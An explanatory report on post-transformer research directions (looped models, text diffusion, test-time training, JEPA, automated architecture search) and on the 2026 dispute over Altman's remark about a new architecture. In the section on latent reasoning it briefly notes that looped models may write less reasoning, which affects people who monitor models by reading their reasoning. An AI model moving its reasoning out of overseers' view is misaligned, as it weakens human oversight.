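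*Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its models, which used up to five loops, reached lower loss than ordinary models at equal training compute. They were mixture-of-experts models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, while Schwethelm's models had no experts, which may explain the disagreement. The training runs were short, with at most 60 billion tokens, so it isn't clear that the advantage would last through a full run.

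Many of the more impressive claims for looping are based on comparing models by parameter count rather than training compute. Together AI reports that Parcae, its looped model with 770 million parameters, matches a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same data. But *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) points out that running a whole model N times multiplies its training compute by about N, so a looped model should beat an ordinary one with the same number of parameters. *Closing the Loop* (2026) makes both comparisons. Its 1.4-billion-parameter looped model beat an ordinary model of the same size on all 12 benchmarks, including by 14 points in school mathematics. It only approached the performance of an ordinary 3.9-billion-parameter model, even though the looped model took 1.4 times as much compute to train.

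### Reasoning without words

Looping also lets a model do latent reasoning, which means working through intermediate steps in its internal numbers without writing them down. When a transformer reasons in words, only the token it has just written passes from its last layer back to its first. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, that token carries at most 17 bits. The state that Huang's model passes from one loop to the next has 1,536 numbers, which can hold thousands of bits. In principle, a looped model could carry forward several unfinished ideas at once, whereas a model reasoning in words has to choose one word at a time.

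The practical effect so far is modest. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* presented a looped model with 26.4 billion parameters that runs its middle layers three times and fits on a laptop. The company also released a research model with an adjustable number of loops. It estimated that, without writing any reasoning, this model could do tasks that take people 16 seconds when it used one pass and 37 seconds when it used three. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed more than two hours in METR's tests, which were different, so loops are far from replacing written reasoning. They may shorten it, since the research model wrote less when it looped more. That matters to people who monitor models by reading their reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab also found that extra passes did not improve the model's recall of facts, in line with the trivia scores above.

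Running more loops can make a model's answers worse. Liu (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, describes "latent overthinking", in which later passes overwrite correct intermediate steps and sometimes undo a finished solution. Liu addresses this with a learned rule for how much of each update to accept. With it, a tiny model of 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving past 20,000 steps. Nobody has shown that this carries over to large language models. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls their response to extra loops unreliable. However, the research model from Thinking Machines Lab kept improving on one reasoning test up to ten loops, twice the number it was trained with.

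Each pass normally adds its own keys and values to the cache as well. Huang's model stores 28 layers but needs the cache of a 112-layer model, which works against the savings hybrid models were built to achieve. *LoopCoder-v2* describes a way to avoid this by running the loops partly in parallel and having them share keys and values. Its 7-billion-parameter models were trained on 18 trillion tokens, and the version with two loops beat the unlooped one on a broad range of programming tasks.

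Larger models have tended to use fewer loops. Huginn, an influential 2025 design with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training, according to the post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, while Loopie, with 20 billion, uses two. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be by far the largest looped model. The news site The Information reported that it reuses its layers in this way. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki responded that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and the post guesses from this that Astra has three or four loops. If the report is right, a frontier model now uses looping, though only to a limited extent. Without a matching model that doesn't loop, outsiders can't tell how much looping contributes.

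### Writing many tokens at once

Text diffusion models write by filling in blanks in any order, rather than from left to right. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, from almost none to all of them, and the model learns to fill them in from the tokens on both sides. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, blanks out the rest and predicts those again. It might fill 64 blanks in 16 rounds, whereas an ordinary model, which writes one token at a time, needs 64. Some versions can also change tokens they filled in earlier.

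The network that does this is usually a transformer. The main change is removing the rule that hides later tokens from earlier ones, because the model now has to use the tokens on both sides of each position.

Filling several blanks at once can produce words that don't fit together. Suppose two blanks should hold the name of a city, and the model assigns equal probability to "San Diego" and "New Orleans". If it picks each word separately, half the time it will produce "San Orleans" or "New Diego". Filling fewer blanks per round avoids this but makes the model slower.

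Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, from May 2026, produces nearly six times as many tokens per pass as Qwen3-8B, an ordinary transformer, with competitive accuracy, according to *What Comes After LLMs?*. It can also write one token at a time, or draft several tokens in parallel and then check them. The tokens-per-pass figure is less impressive than it looks, because ordinary transformers can also draft and check tokens. The fair comparison is with a transformer that uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, without changing the large model's output.

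Diffusion has looked worse in controlled training tests. In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024), Shen Nie and colleagues found that diffusion models improved with compute at about the same rate as ordinary ones but needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. On the measure used to compare the transformer with the LSTM, that is a compute-equivalent gain of about one sixteenth.

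Diffusion models can outperform ordinary language models when training text is scarce. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues trained both kinds of model repeatedly on the same limited text. Ordinary models gained little after about four passes through the text, while diffusion models kept learning for up to about 100, probably because different words are blanked out on each pass. With enough compute, the diffusion models reached a lower loss. This could matter a good deal to laboratories that have plenty of chips but little fresh text, although they could also use those chips for reinforcement learning or to generate training data.

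Diffusion has already worked in a large model. In late 2025, the Chinese company Ant Group converted an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters into a diffusion model, LLaDA2.0. The conversion suggests that the two kinds of model have much in common.

### Weights that change during use

The delta rule, which some hybrid models use to correct their fixed-size memory, is a form of training. Suppose a layer has a table S and should return the value v when it looks up the key k. Its squared error is ½‖Sk − v‖². The gradient, which is the direction in which the error grows fastest, is (Sk − v)kᵀ. Subtracting β times the gradient from S adds β(v − Sk)kᵀ, which is the correction that the delta rule makes. A hybrid with such layers therefore performs a training step for every token it processes, even after its developers have finished training it.

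Test-time training takes this further by replacing the table with something that can learn more. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), Yu Sun and colleagues used a small neural network as the memory and trained it on the text as the text came in. Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google developed the idea in *Titans*, a few months later. Their memory is a small network M with this update:

Uₜ = ηₜUₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

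Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Uₜ

The loss ℓ is the memory's error in recalling the new token's value from its key. An unexpected token produces a large gradient ∇ℓ and therefore a large change to the memory. The η term carries some of that change over to the next tokens, so the memory also retains what follows a surprise. The α term controls how fast old content fades. The model's other parameters stay fixed, and its attention handles recent text.

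Behrouz and mostly the same team generalised this in *Nested Learning* (2025). They treat a model as a set of learners that update at different speeds. Some parts change with every token and others only after long stretches of text, so the slow parts can keep what the fast parts lose. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model, Hope, averaged about 57% on a set of standard tests, compared with 52% for a transformer trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

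Part of that five-point lead may come from a weak transformer baseline. Gated DeltaNet, one of the fixed-memory designs, beat the same transformer by about three points in that comparison. In Lahoti and colleagues' tests, it beat a transformer by only 0.4 points at a similar size and with the same amount of data. Hope's lead over Titans was also about 0.4 points.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), by Arnuv Tandon and colleagues, makes few changes to the transformer architecture. The model's attention covers only a fixed window, but some of its ordinary parameters keep learning to predict the next token as it processes a document. The researchers also trained it beforehand to learn well in this way. With 3 billion parameters and 164 billion tokens of training, its loss improved with longer texts as much as that of a transformer with full attention, and it ran 2.7 times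 as fast at 128,000 tokens. But it was much worse at finding a particular detail in the text, a usual weakness of compressed memory that remains even though this model stores the memory in its parameters.

None of this yet amounts to the continual learning that Hassabis and Sutton want. In these experiments, the model learns from one document and then goes back to its original parameters. A model that kept what it learned from every user would need a separate set of changed parameters for each user, or would have to merge the changes without leaking secrets or overwriting older skills. Separate sets would also raise costs, because chips serve many people cheaply by using the same parameters for everyone. These problems are at least as hard as designing a better memory, and a test on a single long document doesn't measure progress on them.

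### Predicting meaning instead of words

Yann LeCun's alternative to language models, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a numerical representation of missing data instead of the missing pixels or words themselves. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a scene into a list of numbers. A second encoder does the same for the hidden part, such as the next few seconds of a video. A predictor then estimates the second list from the first, and training reduces the difference between the estimate and the actual list.

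LeCun's reason is that most of the detail in a scene is unpredictable and useless. A model that must predict every pixel of a tree in the wind has to predict how the leaves move, while a JEPA model can omit the leaves from its list of numbers and still record that there is a tree. A robot could then plan by predicting the consequences of several actions in this compact form and choosing the best action.

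Training can fail if both encoders turn every input into a list of zeros, because every prediction would then be perfect but the model would have learned nothing. Developers usually prevent this by not training the second encoder directly and instead updating it slowly to match the first. This works in practice but is delicate.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on at most 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. A better controlled test compared VL-JEPA, which connects images to language, with a model that predicts words. Both used the same image encoder and training data, and VL-JEPA did better with half as many trainable parameters.

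These are small systems, with 1.2 and 1.6 billion parameters, and their successes are in vision and robotics. *What Comes After LLMs?* notes that LLM-JEPA, a version for text, hasn't matched large language models on standard benchmarks. That may only be because no one has trained it with much compute. But text already leaves out much of the irrelevant detail that JEPA's encoders have to learn to ignore. People describing a tree, for example, rarely mention individual leaves. The case for predicting meaning is therefore weaker for text than for video.

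### How many of these are new architectures

Despite its name, JEPA is mainly a training method, and Meta's encoders are transformers. Text diffusion is also mostly a new way to train a transformer and generate text with it. Tandon and colleagues describe their problem as one of continual learning rather than architecture design. Looped models change the network's structure but build it from standard transformer layers, so one could describe them as transformers that run their layers on a different schedule. Titans and Hope have the best claim to a new component, though Titans still uses attention alongside it.

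If Altman's successor must be a new network architecture, only the looped designs and the learned memories are candidates, and neither has shown a gain in pretraining compute efficiency close to the transformer's. A laboratory could get a very large improvement from continual learning or better training on video while still using a transformer. Altman's prediction would then be wrong as worded, though he might not see it that way.

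### Kaiser and Kosowski

Kaiser and Adrian Kosowski, the chief scientific officer of Pathway, publicly debated the transformer's future in 2026. Their research also includes arguments for each side.

Kaiser's work suggests that researchers can add whatever the transformer lacks. The Universal Transformer gave it more computation per token by looping its layers. At OpenAI, he later worked on reasoning models, which achieved something similar by writing out their steps, with no change to the network. Both approaches kept attention. A rival also has to compete with a transformer that benefits from years of work on chips, software and training recipes that suit it, so a design that is only slightly better on paper will probably lose in practice.

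The brain changes the connections between neurons as things happen, rather than storing a transcript of the past and searching it. In *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), Kosowski and his colleagues built a language model on that principle. It has many simple units, and the connections between them serve as its working memory. While the model is running, the connection between two units gets stronger when one's activity tends to lead to the other's. At sizes from 10 million to a billion parameters, the model matched transformers of GPT-2's design trained on the same data.

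The Dragon Hatchling matches a design from 2019, which is a respectable start, but it has yet to match the improvements made since then. It is also closer to existing designs than it sounds. On ordinary chips, its changing connections work as a form of linear attention, and it reuses the same parameters in every layer, as Kaiser's Universal Transformer did.

They disagree most about learning after training. If methods like Tandon's can make a transformer learn as it works and keep what it learns for months, Kosowski's main reason for replacing it no longer holds. If every such attempt makes the model forget old skills, a design that stores memory in its connections from the start will look much more attractive. Experiments on single documents can't settle the question. That would take a trial in which both kinds of model do the same job for months with equal compute, and the transformer is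 allowed to keep written notes.

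## Whether the remark was a concession, March and April 2026

The public argument over the remark was mostly about whether Altman, the head of OpenAI, had admitted that the method behind his company's success would not lead to AGI. Marcus thought he had. Altman did not admit this in the Stanford talk, but he came closer to doing so in a magazine profile that appeared at about the same time.

### Marcus's argument

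Marcus published his post in mid-March, about a month after the talk. With the steps numbered, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Altman, who ridiculed Marcus's 2022 essay, now expects somebody to find a new architecture that is as big a gain as the transformer was.
2. Fourteen months earlier Altman claimed to know how to build AGI, so he has retreated.
3. Elon Musk has said that his AI company, xAI, was "not built right", and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta has delayed its latest model.
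4. Three prominent chief executives have therefore shifted in a short time, and other leading figures have doubts too, so insiders are losing faith in pure scaling.
5. The case for scaling as a road to AGI is crumbling, and spending trillions of dollars on data centres is a bad bargain.

Whether Altman's remark was a concession depends largely on what "pure scaling" means. Marcus (2025) had described it in Fortune as the idea of reaching AGI "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (the chips that train most models). Some researchers did talk that way, including Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who wrote in May 2022, "It's all about scale now!" But OpenAI had added large-scale reinforcement learning to its method by September 2024, and Altman had told the Cambridge students in 2023 that AGI needed another breakthrough. If giving up on pure scaling in this narrow sense is a concession,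 Altman made it more than two years before the Stanford talk.

Marcus had also said earlier, after the Cambridge talk, that Altman had changed his mind. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, Marcus again said, in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, that Altman was starting to sound like him, and attributed this to OpenAI's shrinking lead.

### From a bet to a need

According to Marcus's title, Altman concedes that "we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling to get to AGI". In the excerpt Marcus prints, Altman bets that a much better architecture exists and says he would go looking for it. The excerpt doesn't contain the word "need" or mention AGI or scaling. To get from the excerpt to his title, Marcus has to assume that AGI is out of reach without such an architecture, which Altman didn't say.

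The excerpt also leaves out a sentence that makes Marcus's reading less likely. In Smith's transcription, Altman follows the bet by saying that models are "finally" smart enough to help with this kind of research. Marcus replaces that sentence with an ellipsis and adds "[with AI's help]" to Altman's next sentence, about looking for a mega breakthrough. The bracket fairly conveys that AI would help, but readers don't learn that Altman thought the current models had only just become good enough. That is praise for what scaling had produced, and probably his reason for telling students to start looking now.

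One reader who had watched the whole interview objected in the comments under the post. The reader pointed out that Altman had told second-year students they would graduate into a world with AGI, which implied about two years, and had not said that getting there required a new architecture. On this reading, the architecture is a further gain that powerful AI will help to find. The reader did not admire Altman and thought he was mistaking the beginning of an S-curve, which later flattens, for exponential growth.

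This reply is closer to what Altman said in the talk than Marcus's title is. Another comment in the same thread erred in the other direction by saying that Altman expected AGI "on the current transformer trajectory". Altman gave a date for AGI but did not say which architecture would reach it.

Altman's bet at Stanford doesn't take back his claim of January 2025, because a company can know one way to build something and still expect a better way to turn up. He did make that claim, though Marcus's version sounds firmer than the original because it drops the word "confident". The claim was slippery anyway. Futurism noted at the time that Altman appealed to a traditional understanding of AGI although he had once called it a "magic intelligence in the sky".

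### Musk and Meta

Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that he posted this on Thursday 12 March, the day the co-founder Guodong Zhang announced he had left. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that only two of Musk's 11 co-founders were still there. About a dozen senior engineers had also left. xAI had reportedly paused its most ambitious project, an agent called Macrohard meant to do anything an office worker can do, after the project's leader left within weeks of taking over.

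Musk's remedies were also about staff. He apologised to talented people whom xAI had turned down and said he was going back through their applications. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*, he had admitted that xAI's model, Grok, was behind its rivals at coding, and xAI hired two senior people from the coding company Cursor to help it catch up by the middle of the year. He does not blame the transformer or the size of his models in any of these reports. He said the purpose of xAI's merger with his rocket company SpaceX was to build data centres in orbit, so he was planning for more compute.

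Even LeCun, who rejects large language models, attributed xAI's troubles to the loss of its people. He told CNBC that xAI was "kind of a failure" and noted that its founding team had left or been fired, according to The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure*.

Meta's delay is slightly better evidence for Marcus, because it did involve a disappointing model. On 12 March Reuters reported that Meta had postponed the release of its model Avocado from March to at least May because it performed between Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. In internal tests it trailed the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, programming and writing, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. Meta's leaders discussed licensing Gemini for a while. In late January Zuckerberg had told analysts only that he expected the first model to be "good" and to show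 a "rapid trajectory", as The American Bazaar reported, so he hadn't promised that it would lead immediately.

A few days before his post about Altman, Marcus wrote in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* that the efforts of xAI and Meta were two of the most expensive scientific experiments in history, and that both had failed. But an experiment on scaling would have to change only the scale. Meta and xAI had also changed staff, data and training methods, and nobody outside the companies knows which change mattered most. The models that beat Avocado were also large language models, from companies that spend enormous sums on compute. If scaling had stopped working, that should have held back those companies too.

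Marcus is right on the narrower point that chips and money do not guarantee a leading model, which few people at the leading laboratories would have disputed in 2026. Meta already had a successor to Avocado planned, and by 9 April it had unveiled a model called Muse Spark, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman* news listing.

### The other insiders

Marcus added five more names. Sutskever fits the list best, since he had said in November 2025 that current methods would "peter out", though he also expected more scaling to keep bringing improvements. Hassabis fits less well, because three months before Marcus described him as "no longer on board", he had still said that scaling might turn out to be all that was needed for AGI.

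LeCun had been saying for years that he doubted scaling. Fortune (2025) reported that he had told the news agency AFP early that year that enlarging language models would not be enough for human-level AI. Fortune added that most academics in the field seemed to agree. This is good evidence that the doubt was widespread, but it does little to show that insiders changed their minds in early 2026.

Marcus wrote only that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google had "hinted" at scepticism. Nadella laughed off an earlier claim by Altman that OpenAI had more or less built AGI. According to Deep News' *Sam Altman's Expanding Empire*, he thought AGI was still quite far away but that the industry had a good process for making progress. Someone who fully believed in scaling could share this doubt about when AGI will arrive.

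### "A lot of medium-sized breakthroughs"

Nadella was answering Altman's claim that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", which appeared in Forbes' *The Alchemist of AI* (2026), a profile of Altman in the February/March issue. A few days later, Altman called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs. I don't think we need a big one." The quotations reached other outlets through an item in The Verge, which TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reproduces. Techmeme's *A profile of Sam Altman, who says "we basically have built AGI"* credits the profile to Richard Nieva and quotes the first two statements. Deep News published a reworded version of the whole exchange on 13 February.

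The Forbes profile is much better evidence of Altman's view of AGI than the Stanford remark Marcus relied on, because in the profile Altman was talking about what AGI requires. It supports half of Marcus's title. If AGI still needs a lot of breakthroughs, then more data and chips are not enough by themselves, and Altman had retreated somewhat from his confidence that OpenAI knew how to build it.

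Altman told Forbes that AGI doesn't need a big breakthrough, which contradicts the other half of Marcus's title, where Altman concedes that it needs "major" ones. At Stanford, Altman called the kind of discovery he would look for a "mega breakthrough". Together, these statements imply that AGI can arrive without the new architecture. This assumes that Altman didn't change his mind between the interview and the talk, and that he wouldn't call a gain as large as the transformer's medium-sized. Both seem likely, though he was speaking loosely each time.

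He was just as confident in his other public remarks that month. In New Delhi, about a week after the Stanford talk, he said AGI felt "pretty close at this point" and that progress was faster than he had expected, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026).

### Why look for another architecture at all?

Marcus can make a better argument from Altman's priorities than from his wording. A chief executive who is sure that the current method will reach AGI in two years has less reason to tell people to look for a different one, and might instead tell them to build products or help with scaling. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued similarly that big AI companies would find continual learning a much more attractive target if scaling "started to peter out". By that logic, interest in alternatives suggests that the current method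 looks less promising than it did.

How strong a sign it is depends on how often confident leaders say such things too. Suppose a listener starts out thinking that there is a 30% chance that Altman privately doubts the current method. If a doubter would make the remark 60% of the time and a confident leader 10% of the time, hearing it should raise that chance to 72%:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

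But if a confident leader would make the remark 40% of the time, the chance rises only to 39%. These numbers are invented, but they show that Marcus's argument works only if confident leaders are much less likely than doubters to recommend a search for new architectures.

AI companies are probably not much less likely to look for new architectures if they think transformers can reach AGI. Another reader in the same discussion replied that competing companies pursue every avenue they can. Hassabis, who thinks scaling might be enough, says half of Google DeepMind's effort goes into innovation. Altman also had a financial reason to want a better architecture. According to Deep News, he had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly in chips and data centres. A design that did the same work with half the compute could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to him, even if transformers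 were certain to reach AGI.

Altman was also advising students, who don't have the chips to compete with OpenAI at scaling. His remark is only weak evidence for Marcus's view.

### Brockman's bet on text models

OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, Sora, to concentrate on its GPT models when its president, Greg Brockman, spoke to Kantrowitz in about April 2026. In the interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that there had been a debate about how far text models could go, and that "we have definitively answered that question — it is going to go to AGI." He also said that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models" that year.

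Brockman's term "text models" included speech and image generation, because ChatGPT's image generator also uses the GPT architecture. He said Sora belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree", and OpenAI was continuing that line of research only for robotics. He gave lack of compute as the main reason for choosing between the two branches. OpenAI wanted to offer a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and he didn't expect to have enough compute even for those two.

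He also described work on a new pretrained model, code-named Spud, that combined perhaps two years of research. He had spent most of the previous 18 months on the chips and software for such large training runs. OpenAI was therefore still scaling up pretraining and applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained models.

Altman bet that a better architecture exists, and Brockman said that the present line of models would reach AGI. Both can be right, and together their statements fit what Altman told Forbes. If Altman meant to concede at Stanford that AGI needs a new architecture, then Brockman, OpenAI's president, flatly denied it within about two months. One of Marcus's readers had commented that a real concession would show up in what gets funded, but OpenAI favored the GPT models.

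Still, AGI had not arrived, so Brockman was making a forecast, and "definitively answered" was too strong for it. His example, a model that solved a physicist's long-standing problem in 12 hours, is impressive but is a single case. He also runs a company that depends on investors' confidence. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" and said that companies in the field have to make a bet.

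Brockman also didn't promise to keep the transformer as it is. He spoke of pushing the GPT line with "further science and research", and GPT is a product name that OpenAI can keep even if the design changes. GPT-6 Astra still has the name, though it reportedly runs some of its layers more than once. If OpenAI found the new architecture Altman predicted, the company could well use it in a GPT model, and Brockman would say that his bet had paid off.

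Altman's later appearance at Stanford makes it even harder to read the remark as a concession. According to The Decoder, he complained there that a whole generation of researchers had held the field back by being too confident about what scaling couldn't do.

### The data centres

Marcus's conclusion about data centres would not follow even if Altman had conceded everything. A data centre can run many architectures, and companies also use them to serve existing customers. If a successor to the transformer improved faster with added compute than the transformer does, as the transformer did compared with the LSTM, each chip would become more valuable. The buildings may still be a bad investment, and Marcus's worries about the environment and government bailouts are serious, but these concerns depend more on energy use and revenue than on whether transformers can reach AGI.

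The spending also counts against Marcus's claim that insiders are losing faith. In January, Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, and Reuters still described it as investing heavily when reporting the delay to Avocado. Marcus finds such plans baffling. One of his readers suggested that institutions carry on through momentum even after their leaders have changed their minds. That could be true, but a simpler explanation is that the leaders still believed in what they were funding.

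### How the headlines changed the claim

Within days of the clips spreading, Altman's bet had turned into several stronger claims.

| Wording | Source | What it adds to the bet |
|---|---|---|
| "I bet there is another new architecture to find" | Altman, as transcribed by Smith | Nothing |
| The field is "on the cusp" of discovering one | Smith | It is close |
| A new architecture "is coming" | gentic.news | It is certain |
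| Altman "concedes that we need" major breakthroughs "to get to AGI" | Marcus | AGI depends on it |
| Altman "reverses his previous stance" | AI the News That's Fit to Prompt | He used to believe the opposite |

Altman bet that there is an architecture beyond the transformer to find. Enthusiasts turned this into a claim that one is on its way, while critics turned it into a claim that AGI can't happen without one. The enthusiasts' version was easier to correct, because gentic.news itself added further down in its article that Altman had announced no model and given no timeline.

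The critics' version lost qualifications as it spread. Marcus had printed an excerpt from the talk, so his readers could compare it with his title. The summary in *AI the News That's Fit to Prompt* on 16 March quoted none of Altman's words and presented Marcus's interpretation as fact. It also listed "similar retreats by Musk, Zuckerberg, Hassabis, and others", which made a staff exodus at xAI and a late model at Meta look like decisions by Musk and Zuckerberg to give up on scaling.

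## Using AI to search for new architectures, 2025 and 2026

Altman also said at Stanford that models had finally become smart enough to help find the next architecture. Programs had been designing networks for a decade by then, but only from parts that people gave them. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to design others, and one of its designs was a rewired LSTM that predicted text better than the standard one. Other people at Google published the transformer the next year. Zoph and Le's program could not have found it, because every design it could produce combined the current token with the memory from the previous step, and attention needs all the earlier tokens. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of this whole line of work, known as neural architecture search, in which the program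 only selects from options that people have defined. In 2021, David So and colleagues, also at Google, ran an evolutionary search that started from a transformer and found two small changes that cut its training compute by a factor of up to four, but the result was still a transformer.

In principle, language models can search beyond a fixed set of options because they can write any program. But no published design from an automated search has come near the gain Altman described. If that gain matched the transformer's in 2017, it would be roughly 90-fold in compute. Among recent results that allow an estimate, gains range from about 1% to 40%.

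### How the loop works

Xu and colleagues' own system, ASI-Arch, works in much the same way as most of the recent ones. Each round has five steps:

1. A language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others for comparison, summaries of earlier tests and a few notes drawn from about 100 research papers. It proposes a change and gives a reason for it.
2. The same model writes the code. Automatic checks reject proposals that repeat an old idea or that let the network see the tokens it has to predict.
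3. The system trains a small network with the new design from scratch. If the code crashes, another model reads the error message and repairs it.
4. The system scores the result. A third of the score comes from the loss, a third from standard tests, and a third from a language model's opinion of qualities such as novelty and elegance.
5. The design enters the pool of the 50 best or drops out, and a model writes up the lessons of the test for later rounds.

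The loop is affordable because the networks are tiny. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. ASI-Arch's first tests used 20 million parameters and a billion tokens, and its last ones used 1.3 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens:

small test = 6 × (20 million) × (1 billion) = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

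large test = 6 × (1.3 billion) × (15 billion) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

A thousand small tests therefore take about as much computation as one large test. An H100 chip running at 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, would finish a small test in five minutes and a large one in a little over three days. Real searches are less efficient. ASI-Arch used about 10,000 chip-hours for 1,773 small tests, more than five hours each, presumably because tiny networks with unfamiliar code leave most of a chip idle.

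Even the large test is small by commercial standards. By the same formula, Meta used some 50,000 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. Ten tests at that size would take about half a million times as much compute as the thousand small ones, so a laboratory can try many ideas only on models far smaller than the ones it cares about.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, made this kind of loop famous. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts: a language model that varies the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, that scores the variants. AlphaEvolve works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that had stood for 56 years.

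According to Dubach, AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel "inside Gemini's own architecture" by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The quoted phrase is misleading, because a kernel is a routine that carries out a particular calculation on the chip, here a matrix multiplication, and speeding it up doesn't change the network's design. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time. The compute-equivalent gain was about 1.01, which is worth a lot of money to Google but isn't evidence that AlphaEvolve can find architectures.

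People also did more of the work than the word "evolution" implies. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that they spent many months working out which goals and constraints would steer it towards valid solutions.

### ASI-Arch's 105 designs

Xu and colleagues, most of them in Shanghai, used ASI-Arch to search for new linear-attention architectures. They started from DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule but lacks the gradual forgetting of Gated DeltaNet. Of the 1,773 designs tested at 20 million parameters, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. The team retested about 150 of those at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art, and trained five at 1.3 billion parameters.

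The best of the five averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba-2. Its gain over DeltaNet is nearly three times Mamba-2's, as Xu and colleagues say, but is still less than one percentage point. They first released the work as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat the best human Go players. They have since dropped that title, which overstated their results.

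The five finalist designs processed text 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so in the time each finalist took, DeltaNet could have trained on between a fifth and a half more text. The best finalist's loss on Wikipedia text was 2.7% lower than DeltaNet's, an improvement that would take about 1.7 times the compute on Kaplan and colleagues' curve. After allowing for the slower training, the advantage over DeltaNet is equivalent to perhaps 1.2 to 1.4 times the compute, and the comparison doesn't include a transformer.

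Chance may also explain some of the lead. In the same table, Mamba-2 beats Gated DeltaNet by 0.9 points, about the same as the best new design's lead over DeltaNet. Lahoti and colleagues used more than six times as much training text and a different set of tests, and found that Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet scored almost the same.

Xu and colleagues emphasize a graph in which the number of state-of-the-art designs rises almost in a straight line with the number of experiments. But a search that never improved would produce the same line if each new design had the same chance of passing a fixed threshold. Three-quarters of all the designs passed the first threshold. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the method to training data and training algorithms, but it reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it is not a second confirmation.

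ASI-Arch also discarded any design whose training loss fell more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that a bug was leaking the answers. That assumption is nearly always right. But on Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a 10% lower loss corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 8, so the rule would probably have excluded a design that improved on DeltaNet as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM.

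There was little sign of such a design. When Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where each component came from, it classed only 6.6% of the ideas in the 105 best designs as original. It traced the rest to the research papers or the system's earlier experiments. Most of these designs rearranged familiar parts such as gates and convolutions. Applying their lessons did improve other fixed-memory designs, with gains of 2.05 points for GLA and 0.35 for Mamba-2.

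### Autoresearch and later searches

On 7 March 2026, three weeks after Altman's talk, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a 630-line program that anyone with a suitable chip could run. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. Karpathy ran it on code he had already tuned by hand to train a model to GPT-2's quality as fast as possible. According to Dubach, the agent found about 20 improvements that also worked on larger models and together cut that training time by 11%.

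That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.12. Most of the changes adjusted settings or corrected oversights in a transformer, and a five-minute limit favours changes that help immediately. Still, finding 20 real improvements in an expert's code without supervision is useful and supports Altman's modest claim that models can help.

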